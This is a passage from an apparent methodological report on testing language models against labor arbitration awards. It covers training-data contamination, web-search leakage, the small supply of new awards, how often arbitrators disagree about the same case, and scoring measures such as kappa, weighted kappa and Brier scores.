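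A more demanding check changes the facts so that the right answer changes too. In an altered version of the orange juice case, the coffee shop has no zero-tolerance policy and gave two other employees written warnings for the same thing. Most arbitrators would probably reduce the penalty in this version, so a model that still upholds the discharge may be repeating the original award from its training data.

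The model may also be bad at weighing unequal treatment. To distinguish this from memory of the award, the researcher makes the same change in an invented case that no model can have seen. If the model responds to the change there but not in the real case, memory is the more likely explanation. Arbitrators should confirm that the altered facts call for a different answer, which makes this check more expensive than the others. Contamination is also one reason Posner and Saran (2026) used an experiment instead of published cases in *Judge AI*.

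Telling the model to forget the award does not replace these checks. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) asked nine models to answer forecasting questions using only what they could have known before a given date, and reports that this approach fails. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, in models without step-by-step reasoning, such prompts suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19 percent of cases.

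### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If memory inflates a model's score, the model should do better on awards from before its training cutoff than on later ones. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) made this comparison for nine models, using 4,908 court decisions dated up to 2023 and 1,099 from 2025 on. Every model was less accurate on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points.

That decline could look like memory, but Ovcharov could check because two of the models had published training cutoffs earlier than any of the 2025 decisions. If memory explained the decline, those two should have lost more than models trained later. They lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, well within the range of the rest, while Claude Sonnet 5, one of the most recent models, lost the most. A change in the decisions seems the better explanation. However, most of the tasks involved identifying things like the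 type of court or the subject of the case, which a model can usually work out from the text, so the result is weak evidence about whether models have memorized who won.

Arbitration outcomes also change over time. In the Minnesota sample, employers won 46 percent of discipline cases from 1982 to 1989 and 52 percent from 1990 to 1997. Most complete employee victories are also missing from the newer public awards. A model that leans toward employers would therefore score higher on recent awards, which could hide the effect of memory on the older ones. Ovcharov compared decisions with the same label, and a researcher working with awards should likewise compare older upheld discharges with newer ones.

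The comparison also needs many new awards. If the true agreement rate is 65 percent in both periods, and the researcher has 400 old awards and 86 new ones, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 points. The comparison would therefore detect only severe contamination.

### Models that search the web

A model with web access can look up an award it hasn't memorized. If the award is public, an unusual offense and the name of a town might be enough to find it.

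*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search the web while answering medical exam questions. On one older benchmark, the search results contained the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Once a system had found the leaked answer, it was right more than 95 percent of the time on most of the benchmarks. The researchers estimate that this raised overall scores by up to 4 percent. The effect in a test that uses arbitration awards could be larger or smaller, depending on how many of the awards are online.

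Limiting the search to pages from before the award date doesn't work well. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 41 percent of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Similarly, an old report about a fired bus driver could link to a later story about the reinstatement.

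New awards don't solve this problem. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, asked three models about events that happened after all of their cutoffs, and measured how much of the reasoning behind each forecast relied on information from after the permitted date. The share was under 1 percent without search and 17 to 19 percent with date-filtered search.

The simplest remedy is to turn off web access. If the product being tested depends on search, the researcher can supply a fixed collection of pages saved before the award and log every query the model makes and every page it opens.

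Such a collection might include similar awards, since an arbitrator could consult those too, but their outcomes can sway the model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the recorded outcomes of similar cases pulled four of seven models toward the same result in close calls. The researchers tried two instructions to prevent this with one of the models, and neither removed the effect. It would be best to run the test both with and without the similar awards.

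### What it costs to use only new awards

New awards are the safest material, but there are few of them. The usual 95 percent margin of error for an agreement rate *p* measured on *n* awards is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The older Minnesota sample averaged about 86 discipline awards a year. At 65 percent agreement, the margins would be as follows.

| New awards | How long they take to collect | Margin, in points |
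|---|---|---|
| 16 | One year of public Minnesota awards at the 2024 pace | ±23 |
| 43 | Six months at the older Minnesota rate | ±14 |
| 86 | One year at the older rate | ±10 |
| 400 | Almost five years at the older rate | ±5 |

The six-month row is realistic for a current model. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only about six months of later awards by December.

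With 86 awards, the margin is 10 points, so a measured rate of 65 percent is compatible with true rates from 55 to 75 percent. A program that upheld every penalty would score 63 percent on a Minnesota sample that excludes complete employee victories, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the model had done better. Even 400 awards would leave that in doubt. The formula also treats the awards as independent, but a few busy arbitrators decide many of them, so the real margins are probably somewhat wider.

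Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* Their early experiments showed that models had memorized human rights judgments, especially much-discussed ones, so they kept only judgments published from April 2025 on. That left 30, and the model could still have seen about half of them because its cutoff was the end of August 2025. On the 22 cases they scored, the model matched the court 77 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the prompt, while always predicting a violation would have matched it 77 percent of the time. With an older model, they could have safely used more judgments, but they would have learned little about current models.

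The obvious way to get more awards is to pool them from several states. If five states each produced as many awards as the older Minnesota sample, they would supply over 400 in a year. But states differ in which awards they make public, so the researcher should report each state's results as well as the total. Otherwise a change in the mix of states could look like a change in the model.

Unpublished awards, obtained by agreement with the parties or the arbitrator, may be the better choice because their age hardly matters. An unpublished award from 1998 is no more likely to be in a model's training data than one issued last week, though it may reflect older attitudes to some offenses. The researcher should ask both parties whether they ever posted the award, quoted it in a newsletter or filed it in court. The agreement should also cover how the researcher will run the test, since sending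 a case to a commercial model gives the developer a copy. The researcher needs either a contract that forbids the developer to keep the cases or train on them, or a model that runs on the researcher's own computers.

The finished test cases need the same protection, because once they are online with their answers, future models may train on them. Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets for this reason. But outsiders can't check a score on cases they aren't allowed to read. A university or an arbitrators' association could hold the cases and run every model itself, publish a small sample, and retire part of the set each year. If the parties agree, it could release the retired cases so that critics can see what the models were asked.

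## How often arbitrators disagree about the same case

A model that matches 65 percent of new awards might be doing badly or about as well as anyone could, depending on how often a second arbitrator would decide the same case the same way. If experienced arbitrators agree with each other only 60 percent of the time, a researcher has no reason to expect a model to match 90 percent of awards.

An archive of awards, however large, can't show how often arbitrators disagree about the same case, because only one arbitrator hears each case and the award is final.

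Comparing awards in similar cases is a poor way to measure how often arbitrators disagree, because the facts differ. *Do Cognitive Biases Infect Adjudication?* (Malin and Biernat, 2008) describes conflicting awards about employees whose family duties interfered with work. One arbitrator upheld the firing of a county lawyer who stayed home with her partner's young daughters after her employer refused her leave. Another ruled for an employee who lost her job because she couldn't find child care for an earlier shift. The two arbitrators may have disagreed about how far an employer must accommodate family duties. Or they may have agreed about that and responded to different facts, since the county had a good reason for its refusal and the other employer couldn't justify its own. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to give many arbitrators the same case.

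### Experiments with identical cases

Thornton and Zirkel (1990), in *The Consistency and Predictability of Grievance Arbitration Awards*, asked 177 arbitrators to decide six hypothetical cases. Three were variants of one dismissal under a just cause clause, and three were variants of a dispute about what a contract meant. In one variant of each dispute, somewhat more than 70 percent of the arbitrators chose the same award. In the other four variants, fewer than 57 percent did. Changing the facts of a single dismissal was enough to make a fairly clear case contested, so no single rate of disagreement applies to all discipline cases.

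The arbitrators' age, gender, education and experience did not seem to explain the differences. Employers and unions nonetheless prefer experienced arbitrators, and Thornton and Zirkel, in *The predictability of grievance arbitration awards*, consider whether the parties see newcomers as less predictable.

The 1990 study also asked 188 management and union representatives to predict the awards. The spread of the management representatives' predictions matched the spread of actual decisions fairly well. This is of limited use in a single case, because a group of managers can know that about half of arbitrators would reinstate an employee without any of them knowing what the arbitrator in their own case will do.

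Malin and Biernat's experiment was designed to look for bias, but it is more useful here because they published the vote counts for their own cases. In 2004 they wrote to all 634 members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, and 284 replied. Each respondent read four short cases and chose whether to deny the grievance, sustain it in part or sustain it in full.

| Case | Penalty stands | Penalty reduced | Union wins completely |
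|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer suspended for not reporting eight hours early, for lack of child care | 19.4% | 31.5% | 49.1% |
| Employee fired after refusing short-notice overtime three times | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.1% |
| Employee suspended for refusing to extend a shift | 41.1% | 29.3% | 29.6% |
| Employee fired for lateness and absence after using up family leave | 23.9% | 45.6% | 30.4% |

No answer won a majority in any of the four cases, and these were members of the profession's most selective body.

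Two of the cases were based on real awards. The police example came from a 1991 case in which the arbitrator upheld a five-day suspension. Fewer than one in five respondents would have upheld it, so a test that used the award as its answer key would mark more than 80 percent of them wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because the real officer had to come in four hours early, not eight, and attitudes to child care may have changed by 2004. The overtime case came from a 1986 award in which the arbitrator replaced the discharge with a one-dollar fine and wrote that "no arbitrator on earth would sustain discharge on the facts of this case." Almost 45 percent of the respondents would have sustained the discharge.

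Arbitrators probably disagree less about ordinary grievances than they did about these cases. Malin and Biernat chose a subject on which published awards already conflicted, and many grievances are about more familiar offenses. The cases were also much shorter than a real hearing record, so each reader had to fill in missing facts. But everyone read the same undisputed account, so they couldn't disagree about which witness to believe. The respondents seem to have taken the task seriously, since many wrote long explanations.

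The researchers also varied two details in each case, such as whether the grievant was a man or a woman, so the arbitrators did not all read the same text. These differences explain little of the disagreement. In the family leave case, the union won completely in 37 percent of responses when the grievant was caring for a sick child and in 25.5 percent when the grievant was caring for a sick parent. But even among arbitrators who read about the sick child, no more than 44 percent chose the same answer.

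The grievant's sex made no consistent difference. Married police officers won in full 54 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for single parents, but the statistical evidence for that difference was marginal. Some effects appeared only among the 48 women who responded. In the overtime case, for example, they ruled fully for 41 percent of grievants caring for an elderly parent and 14 percent of those with children. With such small groups and so many combinations to test, some differences would appear by chance. Even if all of them are real, arbitrators of the same sex who read the same version still disagreed a great deal.

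The choice of arbitrators can matter more. Bingham and Mesch (2000), in *Decision Making in Employment and Labor Arbitration*, compared labor arbitrators, members of the National Academy, students, and employment arbitrators, who decide disputes for workers without a union. They varied the grievant's sex and the standard for discipline, which made 16 combinations in all. The employment arbitrators reinstated the grievant significantly less often than the other arbitrators. All kinds of arbitrators favored the grievant more under just cause than under the standard in the Model Employment Termination Act, a proposed law for workers without union contracts. A researcher who wants to know how labor arbitrators disagree therefore has to recruit labor arbitrators, rather than whichever arbitrators are easiest to hire, and give them all the same standard.

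### What an arbitrator's identity can reveal

If arbitrators differ, knowing who decided a case should help predict the outcome. Researchers can test this with ordinary archives of awards, but the test doesn't measure how often arbitrators would disagree about the same case.

Bognanno and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their 1,432 Minnesota discharge awards. They measured its fit by pseudo-R², which is 0 if the model fits no better than one that uses only the overall share of each outcome, and 1 if it fits perfectly. The pseudo-R² was 0.053 when the model included facts about the case, the year and the arbitrator's background, and 0.076 when the researchers added the identity of each of the 74 arbitrators. They conclude that the outcome may partly depend on which arbitrator decides the case.

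The rise is weak evidence, because chance could easily account for it. The larger model added 73 labels for individual arbitrators and dropped four background traits that the labels made redundant, a net gain of 69 terms. On average, adding 69 meaningless labels would raise the model's chi-squared statistic, another measure of fit, by about 69, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised it by 76.

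Arbitrators can disagree about the same case even if their identities don't help predict who wins. Suppose two arbitrators decide the same 100 discharges and each upholds 50. Knowing which of them decided a case wouldn't help predict the outcome, because both uphold half. Yet they could agree on all 100 cases or on none. Identity effects measure whether one arbitrator is generally harsher than another, not whether they would uphold the same discharges.

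Comparing arbitrators' records can also overstate how much they disagree. Employers and unions choose their arbitrators, so one arbitrator may get mostly clear thefts and another mostly weak cases about job performance. Their records would look very different even if both would have decided every case the same way. Bognanno and colleagues controlled for the type of offense but had no data on employees' earlier discipline, which can make one theft case much stronger than another.

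A larger study of judges has the same limits. In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) trained models on 13,937 British Employment Tribunal decisions, with and without the judge's identity. Adding the judge's identity raised macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 49.6 to 52.7 for a purpose-built classifier and from 57.2 to 60.1 for a fine-tuned language model, Gemma 4. But the classifier's score fell to 43.4 when the researchers attached the judge's identity to every prediction in the simplest way.

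They then kept each case's text fixed, replaced the judge with 32 others in turn, and measured how much the forecast changed, using KL divergence. For their best model, the average change was 0.141, about the same as when a forecast goes from a 50 percent chance of winning to 75 percent, so the model relied quite heavily on the judge. For a version of Gemma 4 with the judge's name in its prompt, the average was 0.055.

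The swapped judges never saw the cases, though. The experiment measures what a model predicts a judge would decide, after training on that judge's other decisions. Some of those predictions could reflect the kind of hearing each judge usually handles. The learned profiles did separate judges who often end cases on procedural grounds from judges who rule on the merits, but differences in assigned work would produce the same separation. The case summaries also came from finished judgments, so a judge's identity could help the model interpret that judge's writing style. Sójka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the predictive power may come from the wording.

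### Where disagreement comes from

A disagreement about the outcome can begin at several points in a case, and only some of them concern proportionality.

Two arbitrators who would punish a proven offense in the same way may still reach opposite results because they believe different witnesses. Written experiments mostly leave out this source of disagreement, but a staged hearing can include it. *Revisiting the Elements of Just Cause* (Winograd, 2011) describes a dramatized discharge case about missing money, in which lawyers examined witnesses and gave closing arguments. A panel of arbitrators and advocates then explained how each would decide, and the audience voted.

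Arbitrators who accept the same facts and agree on how serious the offense is may still apply different rules. They can differ on how far to defer to the employer, how much proof to require and what to do about an unfair investigation.

Arbitrators require different levels of proof even when the charge is serious. In 648 Minnesota discharge awards involving criminal charges or conduct such as dishonesty and violence, arbitrators named clear and convincing evidence as the standard in 98 and proof beyond a reasonable doubt in 25. In most of the others, they named no standard. Two arbitrators with the same moderate doubts about a witness could easily reach different results if one requires more proof than the other.

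Even when the facts and the rules are settled, arbitrators can differ on how serious an offense is and how much a good record should count. These judgments also shift over time. Malin and Biernat quote Mittenthal's observation that in the 1950s arbitrators often upheld discharge for a first offense of sleeping on the job, while sexual harassment might bring only a written reprimand. By 1997 he thought the positions had reversed. An arbitrator today who disagrees with a 1955 award may still agree with current colleagues, so a researcher shouldn't count old awards as evidence of present disagreement.

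Arbitrators who agree that discharge is too severe may still disagree about the remedy. One may order a written warning with full back pay and another a six-month suspension. Both would have chosen "sustain in part" in Malin and Biernat's experiment, so the spread in the experiment's table understates the disagreement about what should happen to the employee. In a real case, arbitrators might also favor a compromise because they hope to work for both sides again, a pressure that a survey doesn't create.

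Finally, an arbitrator may decide the same case differently at different times. Sylvester Garrett, a prominent twentieth-century arbitrator, compared his colleagues' decisions to those of a judge who starts from a "hunch" and then looks for reasons to support it. Someone who works this way might have a different hunch about the same case six months later. Malin and Biernat showed each arbitrator each case only once, so their results can't separate lasting differences between arbitrators from inconsistency within each one.

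### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among arbitrators limits how often any model can match the awards. Suppose 70 percent of the arbitrators in the pool would uphold the discharge in a certain case, 20 percent would reduce the penalty and 10 percent would cancel it. The award in the archive came from one of them. If each was equally likely to get the case, a model's best answer is "uphold", which has a 70 percent chance of matching the award. That 70 percent is the agreement ceiling for the case.

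Arbitrators would match each other less often than that. Two chosen at random agree if both uphold, both reduce or both cancel, so the chance is

0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

or 54 percent. In general, if *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the shares of arbitrators who choose each answer, the two quantities are

ceiling = the largest *p*

agreement between two random arbitrators = *p₁*² + *p₂*² + ...

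The ceiling for a model is higher than the rate at which two arbitrators agree, because a model can give the most popular answer every time, while an arbitrator drawn at random sometimes holds a minority view. A model that matched 60 percent of awards in cases like this one would be 10 points below the ceiling but would still match the awards more often than a second arbitrator would.

A test's ceiling is the average of the ceilings for its cases. For Thornton and Zirkel's three dismissal variants, it would be in the low 60s percent at most, because only one variant had more than 57 percent of arbitrators giving the same answer. For Malin and Biernat's four cases, it is much lower and depends on how finely the question divides the outcomes.

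| Average over Malin and Biernat's four cases | Three possible answers | Only "penalty stands" or "penalty doesn't stand" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement ceiling | 45% | 68% |
| Two random arbitrators agree | 36% | 59% |
| Agreement from random guessing | 33% | 50% |

With three answers to choose from, two Academy members would agree only slightly more often than by chance. Merging "reduced" and "canceled" into one answer raises the ceiling by 23 points, although the arbitrators' opinions don't change. Some of that increase is chance agreement, which a chance-corrected score removes. With or without that correction, researchers should calculate the ceiling using the same answer choices the model had.

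The ceiling assumes that the model has no information about who the arbitrator was. With that information, a model trained on the arbitrator's past awards could in principle exceed the ceiling by predicting decisions that most arbitrators wouldn't make. This is another reason to leave the arbitrator's name out of the test case. A score above the ceiling can also point to a flaw in the test. If arbitrators' votes imply a ceiling of 65 percent and a model matches 85 percent of the awards, probably either the text reveals the outcomes or the model memorized them in training, and the score doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the arbitrators.

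These two experiments don't establish how high a model could score on a test built on Minnesota awards, however. They used a handful of cases that researchers wrote for other purposes, and an archive could have a quite different mix of easy and hard cases.

### A panel study

To find the ceiling for a particular test, the researcher has to ask several arbitrators to decide a sample of its cases. A study of reasonable size might have seven arbitrators decide each of 60 cases, for a total of 420 decisions. If each arbitrator takes 20 cases, the study needs 21 arbitrators. At half an hour per case, each would work about ten hours, so the researcher should expect to pay them. Malin and Biernat got 45 percent of the Academy to reply, but they asked for decisions on only four short cases.

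The arbitrators should read exactly the same text as the model, with the same instructions about deference and proof. They should answer alone, without looking anything up, and say whether they recognize the case. No arbitrator should receive a file based on their own award. They should answer the same separate questions about guilt, procedure, penalty and back pay, so that the researcher can see where a disagreement began. Each arbitrator should give a reason in a sentence or two.

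The panel should consist of labor arbitrators from several states, including some who don't belong to the Academy. The study should also record whether they used to represent employers or unions. In *Revisiting the Elements*, Winograd and Winograd surveyed arbitrators and advocates on hypothetical facts to check whether such backgrounds influenced their rulings.

A few additions would help to identify the source of disagreement:

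- For 15 of the files, a separate group of seven arbitrators gets the instruction to defer to any reasonable penalty. The difference between the two groups' answers measures how much the choice of standard matters.
- Each arbitrator decides four of their files again several months later, with names and incidental details changed. If they match their own earlier answers only 75 percent of the time, much of the disagreement between colleagues may be inconsistency of this kind.
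- On ten files where the panel split, the arbitrators discuss the case after everyone has answered, and then vote again. If the split disappears once somebody points out an old warning that others missed, it was a reading error and not a difference in judgment.

Small panels make the ceiling look too high. Suppose arbitrators are evenly split between upholding and reducing a penalty, so the true ceiling is 50 percent. Any three of them will split at least two to one, and the average share on the winning side will be 75 percent. With seven arbitrators it is still 66 percent. The share of arbitrator pairs that agree doesn't have this bias, and in this example it averages 50 percent whatever the size of the panel. The ceiling is always between this pairwise agreement rate and its square root. If pairs agree 54 percent of the time, the ceiling is between 54 and 73 percent.

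To narrow the range, the researcher can set aside one arbitrator at a time, take the most common answer among the other six, and check whether it matches the answer of the one left out. The rate of matches tends to be slightly below the true ceiling, because six arbitrators won't always identify the answer that most of the profession would choose.

The researcher should then compare the panel with the original awards. Suppose the most common answer among six members matches the seventh member's answer in 68 percent of cases, but the whole panel's most common answer matches the award in only 58 percent. Some of the ten-point gap probably comes from what the written file leaves out, since the original arbitrator saw the witnesses and read the full record. The arbitrator may also have followed a different standard. A model reads the same file as the panel, so 58 percent is the fairer benchmark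 for the model.

Researchers can also use the panel's votes to sort cases by how much the arbitrators disagree. If four of seven arbitrators uphold a discharge and three reduce it, a model that disagrees with the award may only be siding with the other three. But if all seven would reinstate a worker and the model would uphold the discharge, the model has made a mistake worth examining, even if the original arbitrator made it too.

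## Scoring a model's decisions

A program that upheld every discharge without reading the case would match 52.4 percent of the Minnesota discharge awards. A model that matches 65 percent beats that program by only 12.6 percentage points. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the model errs against employees or in their favor.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two deciders who ignored the facts and answered at random in the Minnesota proportions would still agree on 35.5 percent of the awards. Cohen's kappa, which researchers use to compare people who label awards, also corrects a model's score for this chance agreement.

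With 65 percent agreement, kappa is (0.65 − 0.355) ÷ (1 − 0.355), or about 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

That calculation assumes that the model chooses each outcome as often as the arbitrators did. Most models won't, so the researcher should calculate chance agreement from both sets of answers:

chance agreement = *m₁a₁* + *m₂a₂* + *m₃a₃* + *m₄a₄*

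Here *m₁* is the share of cases in which the model upholds the discharge, *a₁* is the arbitrators' share, and the other pairs cover the other three outcomes. A program that always upholds the discharge has a chance agreement of 52.4 percent, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. A model that upholds 80 percent of discharges and chooses the other three outcomes in 5, 5 and 10 percent of cases has a chance agreement of about 45 percent. If it matches 65 percent of the awards, its kappa is only 0.36.

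Kappa also depends on the number of possible answers. When the only question is whether the discharge stands, chance agreement in the Minnesota sample is 50 percent, and the same 65 percent agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.30.

Disagreement among arbitrators limits how high any model can score, so the label statisticians often give a kappa of 0.46, "moderate," doesn't help much here. In the four contested cases that Malin and Biernat sent to the National Academy of Arbitrators, the kappa between two members chosen at random would have been about 0.04, and a model that scored 0.46 on cases like those would be suspiciously high.

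### Near misses and the direction of errors

The agreement rate and ordinary kappa count every wrong answer as one mistake. If an arbitrator reinstates a grievant with partial back pay, a model that chooses full back pay gets the same score as one that upholds the discharge, even though only the first decision returns the employee to work.

The simplest repair is to put the four outcomes in order, from discharge upheld to full back pay, and count how many steps separate the model's answer from the award. A weighted kappa compares the average distance with what chance would produce:

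weighted kappa = 1 − (average distance ÷ average distance expected by chance)

Equal steps are a rough approximation, because the step from an upheld discharge to reinstatement without back pay decides whether somebody keeps a job, while the other steps concern only money. A researcher might count three points for an error about reinstatement and one for each step of back pay. It may be clearer to drop the scale and report how often the model matched the arbitrator's decision on reinstatement and, where both reinstated, the average error in months of lost pay. The researcher should fix any weights before seeing results, because different weights can change which model scores best.

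Distance leaves out direction. The table below gives invented results for two models on the same 100 discharges, of which arbitrators upheld 52.

| | Harsh model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome as the arbitrator | 65 | 65 |
| One step harsher | 18 | 4 |
| Two or three steps harsher | 12 | 1 |
| One step more lenient | 5 | 19 |
| Two or three steps more lenient | 0 | 11 |
| Average distance from the award, in steps | 0.52 | 0.52 |
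| Discharges the model upheld | 70 | 31 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The two models have the same agreement rate and the same average distance, but an employee would fare much better under the lenient one. Of the 48 discharges that arbitrators overturned, the harsh model upheld 21 and the lenient model 3. Of the 52 that arbitrators upheld, the harsh model reinstated 3 employees and the lenient model 24. Any published score should come with these counts, since anyone using a model to screen dismissals needs to know which mistake it tends to make.

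The lenient model has a higher kappa only because it spreads its answers more evenly over the four outcomes. This lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the higher kappa isn't evidence that the model judges better.

The raw totals of harsh and lenient errors aren't comparable either, because no model can be harsher than an award that upheld a discharge. In this example, a harsh error is possible in only 48 cases, while a lenient one is possible in 80. The harsh model was too severe in 30 of those 48 cases, or 62.5 percent, and the lenient model was too mild in 30 of those 80, or 37.5 percent.

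### Scoring against several arbitrators

All of these measures use one arbitrator's award as the right answer. If a panel has decided the same file, the researcher can instead score the model by the share of arbitrators who chose its answer. If five of seven arbitrators would uphold a discharge, a model that upholds it gets 5/7 of a point.

Scoring against the survey answers can give very different results from scoring against the award. In the case that inspired Malin and Biernat's overtime example, the arbitrator replaced a discharge with a one-dollar fine. Against that award, a model would score 1 for reducing the penalty and 0 for upholding the discharge. Against the survey answers, it would score 0.32 for reducing the penalty and 0.45 for upholding the discharge.

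Contested cases have less influence on the comparison between models because every reasonable answer earns some credit. When the panel is unanimous, a right answer still scores a full point more than a wrong one. The researcher should report the model's average credit beside the panel's agreement ceiling, which is the highest average that any set of answers could have earned.

Giving partial credit for near misses can change which answer scores best. Suppose three of seven arbitrators uphold a discharge, two order partial back pay and two order full back pay. "Uphold" earns the most credit if each answer is scored by the share of arbitrators who chose it. But it is an average of 1.43 steps from the panel's decisions, compared with 1.14 for partial back pay, so scoring by distance favors partial back pay. A model needs to know which scoring rule applies to choose the best answer, so the prompt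 should ask either for the most likely decision or for the one closest to the whole panel.

### Whether stated probabilities are right

A model can also give a probability for each outcome, which is more informative than a single answer. Some labor relations staff already use such forecasts. In the Canada School of Public Service's *CSPS Data Demo Week* (2021), Benjamin Alarie demonstrated a discipline tool from his company, Blue J. The tool uses a statistical model, not a language model, which the company trained on hundreds of decisions after its legal staff coded their facts and outcomes.

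Alarie entered into the tool the case of a clerk with five years' service and a clean record who had acted dishonestly over a colleague's background check. The tool gave a 1 percent chance that an adjudicator would choose a warning, 72 percent for a suspension and 27 percent for termination. In two altered versions of the case, termination became the most likely result, at 53 percent in one and 92 percent in the other. Scoring by agreement would treat those two forecasts as the same answer, although one rated termination only slightly more likely than not.

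Probabilities are useful only if they match what happens, a property called calibration. When a model gives a 70 percent chance that the discharge stands, arbitrators should have upheld the discharge in about 70 percent of those cases. Alarie said that Blue J's results were at least 90 percent accurate in many settings, but that was a claim about the company's products in general. It doesn't establish that a suspension predicted with 72 percent probability is the outcome about 72 percent of the time.

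Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who quoted the Minnesota shares in every case would be perfectly calibrated on the Minnesota awards without having read any of them. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination between cases together. For each case, it is

Brier score = (*p₁* − *o₁*)² + (*p₂* − *o₂*)² + (*p₃* − *o₃*)² + (*p₄* − *o₄*)²

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to an outcome, and *o* is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower is better.

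Take the invented case of the packaging machine operator who cleared a jam without his safety lock and whom the arbitrator reinstated without back pay. A model that gave 20 percent to an upheld discharge, 45 percent to reinstatement without back pay, 25 percent to partial back pay and 10 percent to full back pay would score

0.20² + (0.45 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.10² = 0.415

Using the Minnesota shares as the predicted probabilities would score 1.01 on this case and average 0.645 over the whole sample. A program that always gave a 100% probability to the discharge being upheld would average 0.95. To be worth consulting, a model should score clearly better than 0.645 on awards with the same mix of outcomes.

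It is better to ask the model how many of 100 experienced labor arbitrators who read the case file would choose each outcome, because the answer can be compared directly with a panel's votes. "How confident are you?" could instead refer to the model's own view of the case.

A test with 86 new awards, a year's supply at the older Minnesota rate, can detect only large errors in calibration. Dividing the awards into five groups by the model's stated probability leaves about 17 in each. If arbitrators upheld 70 percent of the discharges in one group, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. A test of this size can support at most two or three broad groups.

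### Repeated runs and margins of error

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can uphold a discharge on one run and overturn it on the next. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, which used 500 appellate cases, found that leading models sometimes changed their answer about which side should win when asked exactly the same question again.

Researchers often reduce the randomness in a model's answers. Watson and colleagues set it to zero when they used DeepSeek to predict the outcomes of employment claims. This makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it hides how close a decision was. Running each case ten times with some randomness shows this. If the arbitrator upheld a discharge and the model upholds it in six of the ten runs, the case contributes 0.6 to the average agreement rate, which is the rate a user who asks once can expect. Scoring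 only the majority answer would count the case as a full match, which is right only for a product that runs the model ten times and uses the majority answer.

The split between runs isn't a reliable measure of how likely an answer is to be correct, because a model may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Extra runs don't make the test larger either, since ten runs of 86 cases still cover only 86 awards.

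Awards by the same arbitrator aren't fully independent evidence either. A model that follows the deferential view of penalties will tend to match most of a deferential arbitrator's awards and miss many of a stricter colleague's. Each further award by the same person therefore adds less information than an award by someone new. If every arbitrator decided the same number of cases, the usual margin of error would grow by a factor of

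√(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of awards per arbitrator and *r* is the correlation between the model's successes on awards by the same arbitrator. With 400 awards from 20 arbitrators, 65 percent agreement and a correlation of only 0.05, the margin grows from 4.7 points to 6.5.

A few arbitrators decide far more cases than the rest, so the formula is too simple and resampling works better. A computer draws 20 arbitrators at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and includes all the awards of each one it draws. It calculates the agreement rate, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. With only a handful of arbitrators, even this range will be too narrow, which is a reason to prefer 100 awards by 50 arbitrators to 100 by five.

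Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, provided both decide the same cases. Suppose one model matches 65 percent of 400 awards and another matches 60 percent. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of almost 7 points. But if both models matched the award or both missed it in 340 cases, and only the better model matched it in 40 of the other 60, the margin shrinks to less than 4 points, before any allowance for arbitrators, and the difference is probably real.

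### Simple baselines

Every model should have to beat the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome, which takes no skill. That baseline has to be calculated from the test set, because outcomes vary by source and year. Bognanno and colleagues cite a survey of 166 published discharge awards from 1986 in which employers won 51.2 percent, close to the Minnesota figure, but unions won outright in only 12 percent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Union Arbitration Wins in Firing Disputes Hit 10-Year High* (2024), unions won 26 percent of awards about discharged workers in 2019, their best year before the pandemic. Their share fell to a low in 2020 and then recovered.

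The Minnesota regression on coded facts was only slightly better than guessing, although a regression of this kind should be harder to beat. Bognanno and colleagues' basic version used about 30 features, including the type of offense, length of service, any last-chance agreement and which side had a lawyer. Outcomes were significantly better for employers when only the employer had a lawyer, but the published figures imply that the regression typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 32 percent, compared with 30 percent from quoting the overall share of each outcome.

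Even that gain is probably too large, since the researchers fitted the regression to the same awards they used to measure it. Some of its features, such as the standard of proof the arbitrator named, are also known only once the award is issued. But the regression had no information about earlier discipline or the strength of the evidence. If a model reads the whole case and still can't beat the regression, it is getting very little from the facts.

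A fairer baseline would be a regression that uses coded versions of the facts given to the language model, including earlier warnings, whether the employer interviewed the grievant, and what happened to co-workers. The researcher could fit the regression to old awards and test it on new ones. The old awards can include ones that are unsuitable for testing the language model because it may have memorized them.

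It is essential to test a model on cases that weren't used to build it. Lambert (1979), in *Policy Capturing Exercise on Labor Arbitrators*, a US Air Force master's thesis, scored 31 textbook cases on considerations such as efficiency, fairness and the effect on the worker. Scores ran from −2, strongly for the union, to +2, strongly for management. The textbook left out the awards, so Lambert couldn't be swayed by them. A statistical model built on the scores classified 74 percent of the awards correctly, compared with 55 percent for always predicting a management win. But Lambert built and checked the model on the same 31 cases, which inflates the result.

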